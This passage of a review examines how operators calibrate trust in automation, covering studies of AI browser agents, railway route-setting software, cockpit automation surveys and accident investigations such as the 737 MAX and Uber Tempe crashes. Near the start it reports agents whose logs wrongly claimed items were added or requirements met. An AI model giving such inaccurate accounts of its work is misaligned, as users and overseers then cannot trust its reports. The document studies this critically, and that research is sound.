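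One participant ordered food through the agent and read in the log that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart contained only two. An explanation of why the agent had added the third item could have been sensible and still useless, because that item was not in the cart.

The second study compared three kinds of summary. People recognised 39% of wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format had its own tasks, so the comparison is rough. The participants' reasons for accepting wrong results are more informative than these percentages. Several wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable or logical, but a sensible plan doesn't show that the agent carried it out properly.

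In the third study, a new interface combined the checklist with the full log and highlighted the relevant evidence. The table gives counts calculated from the published averages.

| | Original log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results accepted (of 24) | 11 | 11 |
| Correct results rejected (of 24) | 2 | 0 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Time to recognise a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

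The new interface saved time, but people accepted exactly as many wrong results as before and were more confident when they did. The checklist may partly explain this, because the researchers filled it in from the agent's log, so participants saw a green tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a real improvement in accuracy. It also measured participants' confidence in their own judgment, which is related to trust in the agent but not the same.

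People can also check a plan before the agent acts. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He and colleagues had people edit an agent's plan for everyday tasks such as currency transactions and then follow its execution step by step. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the study found that involving users in the planning did not support appropriate trust. Users who approve a good plan may still have to catch mistakes when the agent carries it out.

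The browser agent also asked for approval before actions it could not undo. Some participants wanted to suggest an alternative instead of only accepting or refusing. The studies did not test whether the requests helped people catch mistakes, which probably depends on what the request shows. Someone approving a payment would be safer looking at the cart itself than relying on the agent's description, which could be wrong.

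### Robots that explain themselves in words

A language model could answer questions about a robotic arm much as an agent summarises its work in a browser. If the robot's software gave the model only the camera images and the arm's movements, it would have to guess why the arm moved as it did, just as an onlooker would.

The studies of software agents apply to such a robot only by analogy. Their participants reviewed finished work, and in the last study they had about five minutes for each result. The man using the arm, however, has to decide whether to push back before it reaches the wrong object. But he can see the table, and a mistake there is often easier to spot than a wrong price in a long log.

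People seem to react strongly when they notice that an explanation is wrong. In *Understanding on the Edge* (2026), engineers rated explanations that a language model had written for software tests, and one explanation with invented content led to markedly lower ratings. Wrong explanations in cars similarly lowered people's confidence. But the engineers had been asked to scrutinise the explanations, so their ratings do not show how many errors an operator would notice while steering.

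An experiment on explanations after a robot's failure also needs a control condition in which the robot fails and doesn't explain why. In the online study *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), people watched videos of a robot moving objects and, after each one, bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. The robot never apologised or explained its failures, but later successes restored its perceived reliability. If a robot fails, explains why and then succeeds, its user's trust may therefore recover because of the success alone.

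Pagliarani and colleagues want robots to explain themselves mainly through motion, but they also want a robot to yield or ask for clarification when its motion leaves its intent unclear. Asking seems a better use of language than explaining a mistake afterwards. The question "Do you want the cup or the bottle?" shows that the software is uncertain, and the man's answer can correct it before the arm moves.

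### The average link between explanation and trust

Atf and Lewis pooled 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024 and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. This is small by the usual conventions, though they call it moderate. The square of the correlation is about 0.04, so explainability is associated with about 4% of the variation in trust.

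Most of the studies used questionnaires, and Atf and Lewis focused on AI that does not generate text. The pooled figure also does not show whether explanations caused the trust, because people who already trust a system may rate it as easier to understand.

A larger correlation would not necessarily have been a better result. Good explanations could also produce a small correlation, because justified increases and decreases in trust can cancel out when the data are pooled. The correlation does not measure whether the trust was warranted, whether people acted on it, whether they caught more errors, or whether the explanations were faithful.

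### When explanations help and when they persuade

The best argument for written explanations is that they can point an operator to evidence she would not have had time to find. People shown a path through a hard maze relied less on wrong answers, and the checklist helped people spot wrong results about 40 seconds sooner. In the convoy experiments, operators accepted far fewer wrong detours when the message named the hazard. A language model could give such reasons in everyday words and answer follow-up questions, which a fixed display can't do.

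The best argument that explanations written by AI systems mainly persuade is that a fluent system can produce a good reason for almost anything it does. If its reasons sound equally good for right and wrong actions, they don't help the operator tell the two apart. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot is right 80% of the time, and the operator finds its explanation convincing in 95% of those cases.

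| Explanation | Convincing when the robot is wrong | Chance the robot is right if convincing | Chance the robot is right if unconvincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent reason that she can't check | 90% | 81% | 67% |
| Claim that she can check at a glance | 20% | 95% | 20% |

The fluent reason should raise the operator's estimate that the robot is right by only one percentage point, from 80% to 81%. If it makes her feel nearly certain, she is more confident than the evidence justifies. If she finds it unconvincing, the robot is still more likely to be right than wrong, so she would often be mistaken to overrule it. By contrast, the claim she can check gives her good grounds for either confidence or doubt.

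Explanations are therefore more likely to help when they reveal errors in the action, when checking takes much less effort than doing the task, and when the operator has time to check. They are more likely to persuade when the operator is busy, when she judges the plan instead of the result, or when the text repeats the agent's own account of what it did. One correctly completed task may be enough to make people less vigilant again.

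It also matters which claim the operator can check. The man with the arm can confirm there is a glass on the left and still be wrong about why the arm went right. "I'm heading for the bottle" would help him more, because he knows he wants the cup. But a language model could also get the goal wrong, so the software should take the object's name directly from the controller and use the model only for the wording.

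## Surveys and field studies of operators at work

Operators who work with the same automation for years can learn how it behaves even if it never explains its actions. Most experiments are too short to show this learning, but surveys and observation at work can record it. Researchers don't control what the automation does at work, however, so it is harder to tell why an operator trusts it.

### Railway signallers and automated route setting

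*Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) studied British railway signallers who use Automated Route Setting (ARS). ARS sets each train's route from the timetable and decides which train goes first when some are late. The signaller monitors it and steps in when necessary. ARS doesn't show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict this from experience.

Signallers can switch off automatic route setting (ARS), but they rarely do except in extreme disruption. More often they disable it on one stretch of track or set a route before it does. This is supervisory control, but the signaller and the software set routes in the same area at the same time, so it is closer to shared control than the on-or-off automation in most experiments.

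A researcher sat beside signallers at eight workstations for 90 minutes in the late afternoon and recorded their activity every five seconds. She observed 21 signallers in 24 sessions. All were men with at least five years' experience of ARS.

| Activity | Average share of time | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 48% | 16–73% |
| Quiet time (not signalling) | 22% | 4–66% |
| Planning | 11% | 3–23% |
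| Intervening | 9% | 1–19% |
| Communicating | 8% | 0.4–21% |

Signallers at the same workstation dealt with nearly the same trains, so Balfe and colleagues attribute much of this variation to the signallers themselves, one of whom chose not to use ARS at all.

Afterwards the signallers rated 19 statements about ARS on a five-point scale. The average answer to "I trust ARS" was neutral. They all agreed that ARS performs well in normal running, but they strongly disagreed that it does so during disruption. They trusted it in some conditions and not in others, which Lee and See call temporal specificity. Most also considered ARS less competent than themselves, yet nearly all left it on.

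Balfe and colleagues examined how trust related to behaviour by comparing the signallers who intervened most with those who intervened least at the same workstations. Those who intervened least trusted ARS more and were more likely to say that they understood how it works and why it makes its decisions. The two groups differed on only one of the six statements about reliability and competence. The researchers conclude that understanding may matter more than reliability in real safety-critical systems, whereas laboratory studies had consistently found that reliability and competence mattered most.

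This probably conflicts less with the laboratory findings than it appears to. Experimenters make automation reliable for some participants and unreliable for others, so differences in reliability can affect trust. The signallers all used the same system and agreed that it ran normal traffic well, so their views of its reliability could explain little of the difference between them. If ARS had sent trains to the wrong platforms, reliability might have mattered a great deal.

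The statistical results should also be treated with caution. The main comparison involved 13 people, eight who intervened little and five who intervened a lot. With 19 statements and three kinds of activity, there were 57 comparisons, of which about three would pass the usual significance threshold by chance. Nine passed, but none would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. It is also unclear whether 90 minutes of observation shows how a signaller usually works. The researcher happened to observe one signaller twice at the same workstation, on two days without problems, and the signaller intervened far more on one day than on the other.

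Signallers who intervened little were also more likely to agree that ARS gives explicit information on its intended actions, even though it does not indicate which route it will set. Perhaps they knew how it behaved so well that they felt informed, or perhaps people who like a system rate everything about it more favourably. In that case, their answers about understanding may be inflated too, since nobody tested whether they could predict what ARS would do.

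Even if the signallers who intervened less did understand ARS better, the study can't show that this made them intervene less. Signallers who leave ARS alone may see more of what it does and learn from that, or a third factor, such as temperament, may affect both. Balfe and colleagues count interventions as disuse, but some may have been good decisions, such as holding back a train because the signaller knows that ARS handles a particular junction badly. The researchers did not measure whether interventions reduced delays, so nobody knows which group's trust was better calibrated.

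### What experience changes

Laboratory participants are often students new to both the task and the machine. Balfe and colleagues point out that some kinds of trust may need more time to develop than an experiment allows. Signallers have trained for the work, are confident in their skill and have watched ARS handle late trains for years.

An explanation of routine behaviour is less useful to a signaller. He doesn't need to read that ARS chose a route because of the timetable, but he may still need an explanation for an unusual decision. Among the statements about understanding, the signallers agreed least with the one about why ARS decides as it does.

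Experience also seems to change how people monitor. The signallers alternated between sitting up to watch closely, for an average of 13 seconds, and sitting back for more relaxed watching, for an average of 27 seconds. They often intervened after a relaxed spell, so they were still taking in information during it. Balfe and colleagues suggest this is a sensible way to save effort, which fits Neville Moray's argument that checking a reliable machine less often can be the best policy.

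Monitoring was not significantly related to any of the trust ratings, but quiet time was. The signallers with the most quiet time found ARS easier to understand and were more inclined to assume it was right when they were unsure of a decision. The researchers see this as a possible risk of complacency. However, none of the signallers left the workstation for as long as three minutes, and the study set no standard for how often they should have monitored.

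### Pilots surprised by their own aircraft

Airline pilots are also trained professionals, but many say their automation still surprises them. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reported a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. (A glass cockpit shows flight information on computer screens.) The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload and errors.

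Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, repeated two of Wiener's questions with pilots of the Boeing 737-300. They also asked for descriptions of actual surprises, which ratings alone can't provide. Most of the questions concerned the flight management system, which can follow a programmed route from shortly after takeoff to landing.

| Pilots | Automation still surprises me | There are modes or features I don't understand |
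|---|---|---|
| Wiener: 757, over a year's experience | about 55% | about 20% |
| Sarter and Woods: 737-300, all 135 who replied | 67% | 45% |
| No earlier glass cockpit (104) | 72% | 54% |
| Earlier glass cockpit (19) | 42% | 11% |

Sarter and Woods say their ratings basically replicate Wiener's, but the share of pilots who did not understand some modes was more than twice as high. This may be partly because most of the pilots in their sample were flying their first glass cockpit.

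The survey went to 887 pilots, and 15% replied. Pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply, in which case 67% is too high for the airline as a whole. But about 90 pilots reported being surprised, so the share was at least a tenth even if none of the others ever were, and that is still high for a system that flies passengers.

Their descriptions are more useful than the percentages. In 25 reports, pilots said that they could not see how the computer calculated its climb or descent path, so they sometimes couldn't anticipate or understand what it did. In one case, the crew had entered a cruising altitude of 31,000 feet and did not change it when air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. The aircraft flew past the point where the display showed that the descent should begin, without descending. By the time the pilots worked out why, its speed had fallen from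 280 to 190 knots. They started the descent themselves, and the computer then took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path.

The pilots had forgotten to update the altitude entry; the computer had not failed. A message that the entry no longer matched the flight would have alerted them while there was still time for a normal descent. Without one, a crew could easily blame the computer and trust it less, or correct the entry on the next flight without learning why it mattered.

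In Wiener's summary, pilots ask what such automation is doing, why it did that and what it will do next. These are the three parts of transparency as this report defines it. Sarter and Woods added a fourth question, "how in the world did we get into that mode?"

### How a pilot loses track of the mode

An airliner typically has about 25 automatic modes for controlling thrust, direction and altitude, according to a 2004 Boeing report quoted in AeroSafety World (2008). An aircraft can react differently to the same situation depending on which modes are active, so a pilot who mistakes the mode will mispredict what the aircraft does next.

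Suppose a pilot selects vertical speed mode and asks for a climb of 2,000 feet per minute. The automation raises the nose to hold that rate. If the engines can't sustain it, the aircraft slows down. When the speed leaves its target range, the automation switches by itself to level change mode and lets the climb rate vary to protect the speed.

A pilot who misses the mode change still believes that the aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet per minute. When the climb slows, she may suspect a fault, although the automation has just prevented a dangerous loss of speed. Or she may not notice, and fail to reach the altitude she promised air traffic control. This is mode confusion, which has also contributed to fatal accidents. Here the mode changed without the pilot pressing anything. Pilots sent Sarter and Woods 28 reports of such uncommanded changes, and this one was the most common.

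The new mode's name appears on the main flight display, and a green box briefly highlights it. Yet pilots miss 30–40% of these changes, according to the Boeing report quoted in AeroSafety World. Not all missed changes are dangerous. A pilot who expects the aircraft to level off at a chosen altitude loses little by not reading the label when it does. But a pilot who reads "level change" learns only what the automation is doing, and she has to know the rule about airspeed to understand why and to predict when it will happen again.

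Sarter and Woods also tested 20 airline pilots on a simulator. When the pilots had to abort a takeoff, 65% were unaware that the automation was controlling the thrust, so they did not switch it off to get full manual control. Some of them could describe the settings correctly afterwards, which shows that pilots can fail to use what they know under pressure. Only four of the 20 managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of these said he had followed the standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing.

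This is also a reason to be careful with the signallers' answers. Someone can truthfully say he understands how a system works and still be unable to use that knowledge in the few seconds when he needs it.

### Comfort without understanding

Surprises seem to become rarer with experience. For *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward (1999) surveyed Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at a large US airline, using 15 of Wiener's questions and a new one. They sent out 2,909 surveys and got 575 back. The pilots who responded had flown automated aircraft for about 3,000 hours on average, and they still tended to agree that the automation surprised them (3.4 on a five-point scale). But those with more hours in automated aircraft agreed less, and they were also less likely to say they did not understand some modes.

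Hutchins and colleagues conclude that experience with automation makes pilots more comfortable with it. That is plausible, but they surveyed each pilot only once. Pilots who disliked the automation may have moved to other aircraft when they could, which would make those with many hours a more contented group. Only a study that follows the same pilots over time could separate learning from this selection.

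Some pilots said that the automation surprised them and that they didn't understand some of its modes, but also that it helped them stay ahead of the aircraft. Hutchins and colleagues call this attitude "automation as magic", after a word pilots had used in interviews. Of the 547 pilots in this analysis, one group of 105 scored very high on it. They tended to have less experience than the largest group, who were comfortable with the automation. "Magic" is the researchers' interpretation of a statistical pattern, not something the survey asked about, but it fits Lee and See's idea that trust can be based on performance alone.

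Such trust may be adequate on a routine flight, but it helps the pilot little when the automation does something new, because she can't tell which of its past successes still apply. Sarter and Woods suggest that more time with the system may not solve this, because pilots can get by with a few familiar modes and avoid the rest, so they have less and less reason to fill the gaps in their knowledge.

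Pilots may also describe what they should do instead of what they do. The new question in the 1999 survey was whether they always consult the mode display. Several admitted that they did not and wrote in the margin that they knew they should, so some of the pilots who said they did may not always consult it either.

### Cars that people drive every day

Balfe and colleagues expect their findings to matter for automated cars, but drivers' experience is only partly comparable to signallers'. Signallers regularly see ARS struggle with disruption, so they know its limits. The owner of a partly automated car may drive for months without meeting the conditions it can't handle. In the two-month study of adaptive cruise control by Beggiato and colleagues, which Walker and colleagues describe, drivers forgot the limits they had never encountered. Long experience can therefore improve or weaken a person's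 understanding of a system, depending on whether they encounter its limits.

Relaxed monitoring is also riskier in a car. The signallers' quiet periods at the desk lasted 20 seconds on average, and little usually goes wrong on a railway in that time. At 100 km/h, a car travels more than half a kilometre in 20 seconds. A driver who looks away without harm for several months can reasonably conclude that it is safe, but her experience may not include a stationary object in her lane.

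Surveys of everyday users can also overstate trust, because drivers who distrust the automation can switch it off and so drop out of the sample. In a hypothetical group of 100 owners, 60 use the steering assistance regularly and 40 have switched it off. If 48 of the users and 8 of the others trust it, a survey of users would find that 80% trust the system, although only 56% of all owners do. The survey would also leave out the 40 owners who could say most about disuse.

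Not all drivers who switch off steering assistance distrust it. One may switch it off because it once pulled her towards the kerb, another because the tugging annoys her, and a third because she likes to steer. An explanation might persuade the first driver to use it again, but it wouldn't change the third driver's mind.

### Asking people whether their trust is right

Researchers could try to avoid these difficulties by asking people directly whether they trust a system the right amount. Rehman (2026) did this in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, an online survey of 342 people in South Korea, mostly in their twenties. Each participant chose one AI system they had used, such as a chatbot or a recommendation service, and rated it on five-point scales. The study was not about shared control, and it did not record which systems people chose.

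People who found their system more explainable and transparent also said they understood it better, and those who felt they understood it trusted it more. Trust was linked somewhat more strongly to perceived accuracy than to understanding (standardized coefficients of 0.49 and 0.39). Balfe and colleagues found the opposite order, and the difference supports the idea that reliability's effect on trust becomes apparent when people are judging systems that differ in reliability.

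People who trusted their system more were more likely to say that their trust matched its performance (0.63), and those who said so reported relying on it more (0.60). On a quick reading, these results seem to link explanations to well-calibrated trust.

But the survey measured only what people thought of their systems, not how well the systems performed. Suppose two people follow every recommendation they get and are certain that their trust is justified, but one person's system is right 95% of the time and the other's is right 60% of the time. Their questionnaires would be identical. To tell them apart, a researcher would need a record of when the advice was right, which neither person can supply through introspection.

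People who overtrust a system are the least likely to know it, since they would trust the system less if they did. This may be why the link between trust and self-assessed calibration was so strong. If the scale had measured real calibration, people with excessive trust would have scored high on trust and low on calibration, which would have weakened the link. Rehman acknowledges that people who trust a system may feel confident in that trust even when it is excessive. He also notes that one of the three calibration statements was "I rely on the system appropriately", which may have inflated the link between calibration and reliance.

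He recommends that organizations periodically show users cases where the AI was wrong, so that users can check their trust against evidence. The same approach could improve field studies. Researchers could show signallers recorded traffic, ask them what ARS will do next and whether they would allow it, and compare their answers with what ARS did and how late the trains ran. This would test how well signallers understand ARS, rather than relying on their own account, and show which of their interventions were worth making.

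## Accident investigations and the rules that followed

Misplaced trust does little harm on most working days, so field studies rarely observe its consequences. Accident investigators study the exceptions, often with recordings of what the automation did and how the operator responded, but they have to infer what the operator believed. Most of the cases here involve supervisory control, but the Boeing 737 MAX comes closer to shared control because its pilots and software moved the same part of the tail.

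### The Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston. The next evening it ran aground near Nantucket Island with 1,509 people on board, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

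The ship's autopilot followed a programmed route using positions from a GPS receiver. Within about an hour of departure, the receiver's antenna cable came apart. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its heading and speed since its last known position. These estimates did not correct for the wind and sea, which were pushing the ship to the west-southwest. The error reached 17 miles over about 33 hours, an average drift of about half a knot, which is too slow for anyone to feel.

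The receiver did signal the change. It chirped for one second, like a wristwatch alarm, and from then on its screen showed the letters "SOL" and "DR". But the screen was only about three inches high and stood in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch sat. The receiver had a switch for an external alarm, which the installer had left unconnected. The officers knew what the letters meant and copied the ship's position from that same screen onto a chart every hour, but all of them testified that they hadn't noticed the letters.

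The console showed no sign of a problem. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot did not check for those marks because its designers had expected a receiver without satellite signals to send empty fields. The radar screen therefore continued to show the ship on its planned track, on the same detailed map as before.

The officers also relied on an alarm that could not detect this failure. The autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoning position and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations used the same compass and speed readings, so the two positions matched even though both were wrong. The alarm had usually sounded when the GPS failed on earlier voyages, and the NTSB thinks the officers took its silence to mean that the GPS was working.

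They had other clues. Early that evening the chief officer saw a radar target when and where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He did not confirm it by sight, and it was probably a different buoy, 15 miles from the right one. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When lookouts reported red lights to the side and blue and white water ahead, he took no action.

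The NTSB says the crew failed to detect the error for "more than 34 hours", which matches the length of the whole voyage, from 12:03 on the first day to 22:25 on the second. Counting from the first loss of satellite data in the ship's log, at 12:52, gives about 33 and a half hours, which may be why other accounts give different figures.

The board listed the officers' overreliance on the automation first in its statement of probable cause. It also blamed the company for not training them adequately, the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer for ignoring the clues.

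Overtrust fairly describes the second officer's reasoning, since he used the display to dismiss evidence against it, but it fits the earlier part of the voyage less well. The GPS had worked reliably for years, and nothing on the console distinguished a measured position from an estimated one. In Lee and See's terms, the officers' trust lacked temporal specificity, partly because the console didn't show when that trust should have changed. A label such as "estimated position, no satellites" on the radar map, where they were looking, would have given them a reason to doubt the position.

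But the crew could also have found the error without a better display. The ship had a second navigation system, Loran-C, which used radio stations on land and showed the correct position after the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems that afternoon and found their positions about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the size of the error, which had probably passed ten miles by then. The board concluded that nobody had deliberately cross-checked the two systems.

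### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after takeoff. All 189 people on board died (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, and on both a software function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

MCAS works while a pilot is flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It responds to a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, because a wing loses lift (stalls) if this angle becomes too large. MCAS lowers the nose by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots use a switch to tilt the same surface, and they call this trimming the aircraft.

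KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes the fault on the Lion Air flight. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Engineers had just replaced the left sensor, and the new one read about 21 degrees too high. Each time MCAS acted on this reading, it could tilt the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. If a pilot trimmed the nose back up, MCAS paused for five seconds, then started again. Two uncorrected activations were enough to reach the nose-down limit.

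The captain kept control for several minutes by trimming against MCAS each time it activated. He then handed over to the first officer without telling him that he would need to do the same. MCAS next activated for eight seconds and moved the trim from 5.4 units to 3.4. The first officer brought it back only to 3.6. After further activations, he was pulling on the control column with 103 pounds of force, and the aircraft was still descending.

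Neither pilot could have known about MCAS, because it was not in their manuals or training. Boeing had proposed leaving it out of the manual, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had agreed. Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked in the background, that pilots would not normally encounter it, and that they could handle a malfunction with existing procedures.

The cockpit displayed many effects of the faulty sensor but not the cause. From liftoff, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, although the speed was fairly high and the aircraft nearly level. Messages showed that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. Boeing's certified design also included a message for when the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the installed software showed it only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not chosen. The pilots' usual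 reaction was also misleading, because pulling back on the column normally interrupts automatic nose-down trim, but Boeing had disabled this for MCAS.

Investigators can only partly reconstruct what the pilots believed. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed, which suggests that he doubted the instruments. He also spent minutes finding and reading the checklist for unreliable airspeed. KNKT concluded that the crew never identified the problem.

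Another Lion Air crew had flown the same aircraft with the same sensor the evening before. They knew nothing about MCAS either, but after it had activated 12 times in about three minutes and 40 seconds, they switched off the electric trim and flew on to Jakarta using the manual wheel. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit had helped by pointing out that the aircraft was diving. The captain later reported the messages he had seen but not the shaking column or the runaway trim, so the next crew had no explanation from either their colleagues or Boeing.

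Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that, before the Ethiopian crash, regulators ordered airlines to give pilots Boeing's instructions for this kind of malfunction, though without formal training. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report of 2019, the crew switched off the electric trim but could not trim the aircraft with the manual wheel. The electric trim later came back on, and so did MCAS.

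| Flight | Information about the malfunction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 043, 28 October 2018 | None | Crew switched off the electric trim and landed |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | None | Crew trimmed against MCAS, then lost control |
| Ethiopian 302, 10 March 2019 | Boeing's written instructions | Crew switched off the electric trim, then lost control |

Three flights are far too few to measure the effect of the information, and the crews differed in other ways. But they do show that an explanation was neither necessary for survival nor enough to ensure it, since the first crew survived without one and the third crashed after the industry had supplied one.

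Investigators still disagree about the Ethiopian crew. Ethiopia's final report attributes the crash to repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB commented that the crew could have recovered by properly following existing procedures. BEA (2023), the French investigation bureau, accepted the findings about MCAS but wanted more analysis of the crew's performance before MCAS activated. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a crew may be able to recover from a fault that the manufacturer should never have allowed.

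The missing explanation and the faulty design were separate problems. A description of MCAS would have helped pilots recognise what was happening, and KNKT believes it would have improved their chances, but it would not have stopped MCAS from acting on a false reading from the single sensor it depended on.

The pilots had never heard of the function, so overtrust in it explains little about their actions. Boeing's safety analysis is closer to a case of misplaced trust, though in pilots rather than automation. It assumed that pilots would respond correctly and in time, and KNKT found that some of these assumptions were wrong.

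### The Tempe crash and partly automated cars

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself while an employee behind the wheel supervised. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 metres ahead.

The software kept tracking her but never identified her as a pedestrian. Fortune (2019) reports that it classified her first as a vehicle and then as several other things, and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not accounted for people who cross a road away from a crosswalk. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer avoid her. It sounded an alarm only 0.2 seconds before impact, according to Streetsblog SF's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019). At its speed, the car was then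 about four metres from her.

Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to reduce erratic behaviour, according to Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*. Volvo's factory-fitted collision-avoidance system was also off. The design therefore depended on the operator, who was looking down towards the centre console. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* says she had put her phone there.

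In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators inadequately and doing too little to address their complacency.

An attentive operator could have braked without a warning from the car, so the lack of one doesn't explain why she wasn't watching. But without a warning, she had no second chance to react. A display of what the software had detected would not have helped, because she was looking elsewhere, but a sound several seconds earlier might have. Uber would then have had to decide how often the car should sound an alarm about objects it couldn't identify, many of which would have turned out to be harmless.

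It is harder to establish what she believed about the car, because the crash alone can't show why she looked away. She may have trusted the car too much, but she may also have been bored or have ignored a duty she understood perfectly well.

Investigators have met the same difficulty with cars on sale to the public. Later in March 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot, a Level 2 system that the driver has to supervise, left its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit a barrier. The NTSB's 2020 report attributed the crash to the limits of the steering system and to the driver's failure to respond, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot. He had told his family that the car had steered towards that barrier before, so an explanation of the fault would have told him little. He may instead have needed a prompt at the right moment, or a system that didn't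 let him look away.

The way a company presents its system can also shape what drivers expect. When the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed a long investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it described a gap between what drivers expected and what the system could do. It criticised the system's weak checks on drivers' attention and suggested that the name "Autopilot" could encourage people to expect too much. This is plausible, but the crashes don't show whether those drivers would have behaved differently if the system had had a more modest name. Many of them also had several seconds to see the hazard, regardless of the system's name.

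### A warning that people switched off

False alarms can lead to the opposite mistake. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 hit a hill as it approached Guam's airport, and 228 of the 254 people on board died. Air traffic controllers on the island had a system that used radar to alert them when an aircraft flew too low. It had produced so many unnecessary alerts that the FAA, which ran it, suppressed all alerts within 54 nautical miles of the radar. The system covered only 55 nautical miles, so it could issue alerts only in a ring one nautical mile wide, over the ocean.

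In its 2000 report, the NTSB attributed the crash mainly to how the crew flew and monitored the approach, and it named the FAA's suppression of the alerts as a contributing factor. With the original settings, the system would have alerted the controller about a minute before impact.

False alerts can lead people to distrust such a system. Suppose that one approach in 100,000 is dangerously low, and that the system always detects it but also gives a false alert on one safe approach in 200. In 100,000 approaches, it would produce about 500 false alerts and one real one. A controller who dismissed every alert would be right 99.8% of the time, but the one real alert could be for an airliner about to hit a hill.

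This is disuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, although the choice was made by the FAA rather than the controller on duty, who had no alert to ignore. The FAA had reason to distrust individual alerts, but its remedy removed the real ones along with the false ones. Better settings would have been the obvious solution. An alert that also showed the aircraft's height above the ground might have helped controllers dismiss the false ones quickly. Uber handled unwanted braking much as the FAA handled unwanted alerts, by removing a protection that would sometimes have been necessary.

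The Royal Majesty's depth alarm is a different case, because the crew seem to have forgotten it rather than distrusted it. They normally set it to zero in port, where it would otherwise have sounded all the time, and nobody reset it at sea. The NTSB found that it could have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

### What accident reports cannot show

Accident reports give better evidence of what machines did than of what operators believed. The Royal Majesty's log recorded when the satellite data stopped, and the reason the 200-metre alarm stayed silent is clear from the design. The ship's officers testified, but they could be blamed for the accident, and the NTSB wrote only that they "may have believed" a second source of position data was unnecessary. The Lion Air pilots died in the crash, so they could not testify.

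Investigators also see only the trips that end in accidents. Suppose that 15 of 20 drivers who crashed while using steering assistance were looking away when the hazard appeared. If three quarters of drivers also look away at comparable moments on trips that end safely, the figure shows no link between looking away and crashing. Crash reports don't include those safe trips for comparison. They also can't show how many accidents an explanation has prevented, because nobody investigates a voyage on which the crew notices a GPS failure and the ship reaches Boston safely.

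KNKT had something close to a comparison group for the stall warning on the Lion Air flight. Boeing had records of 27 flights between 2001 and 2018 on which the warning shook a 737's control column during or soon after takeoff. Eighteen crews returned to the airport, three diverted and five continued to their destinations. The outcome of the other flight was unknown. Crews can evidently cope with this warning, even when it is false. But most of these aircraft were older models without MCAS, so the records don't show how many crews would have coped with the warning and MCAS together, or whether an explanation would have changed that number.

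Hindsight is another problem, because someone who knows where the Royal Majesty ended up can easily pick out the missing buoy and the red lights from a long and otherwise dull voyage. The second officer had to recognise their importance while a convincing map showed that all was well. The board made allowance for this in at least one instance. It judged it reasonable that the officer did not respond when fishermen radioed a cruise ship at a position about 17 miles from where he believed he was.

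Finally, "probable cause" is a judgment about which causes matter most, and agencies with access to the same recordings can disagree, as they did over the Ethiopian crash. The number of reports that mention overreliance partly reflects how investigators prefer to describe accidents. Investigators also write for safety purposes, and KNKT warns that its reports may mislead if people use them for anything else.

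### Rules on informing operators

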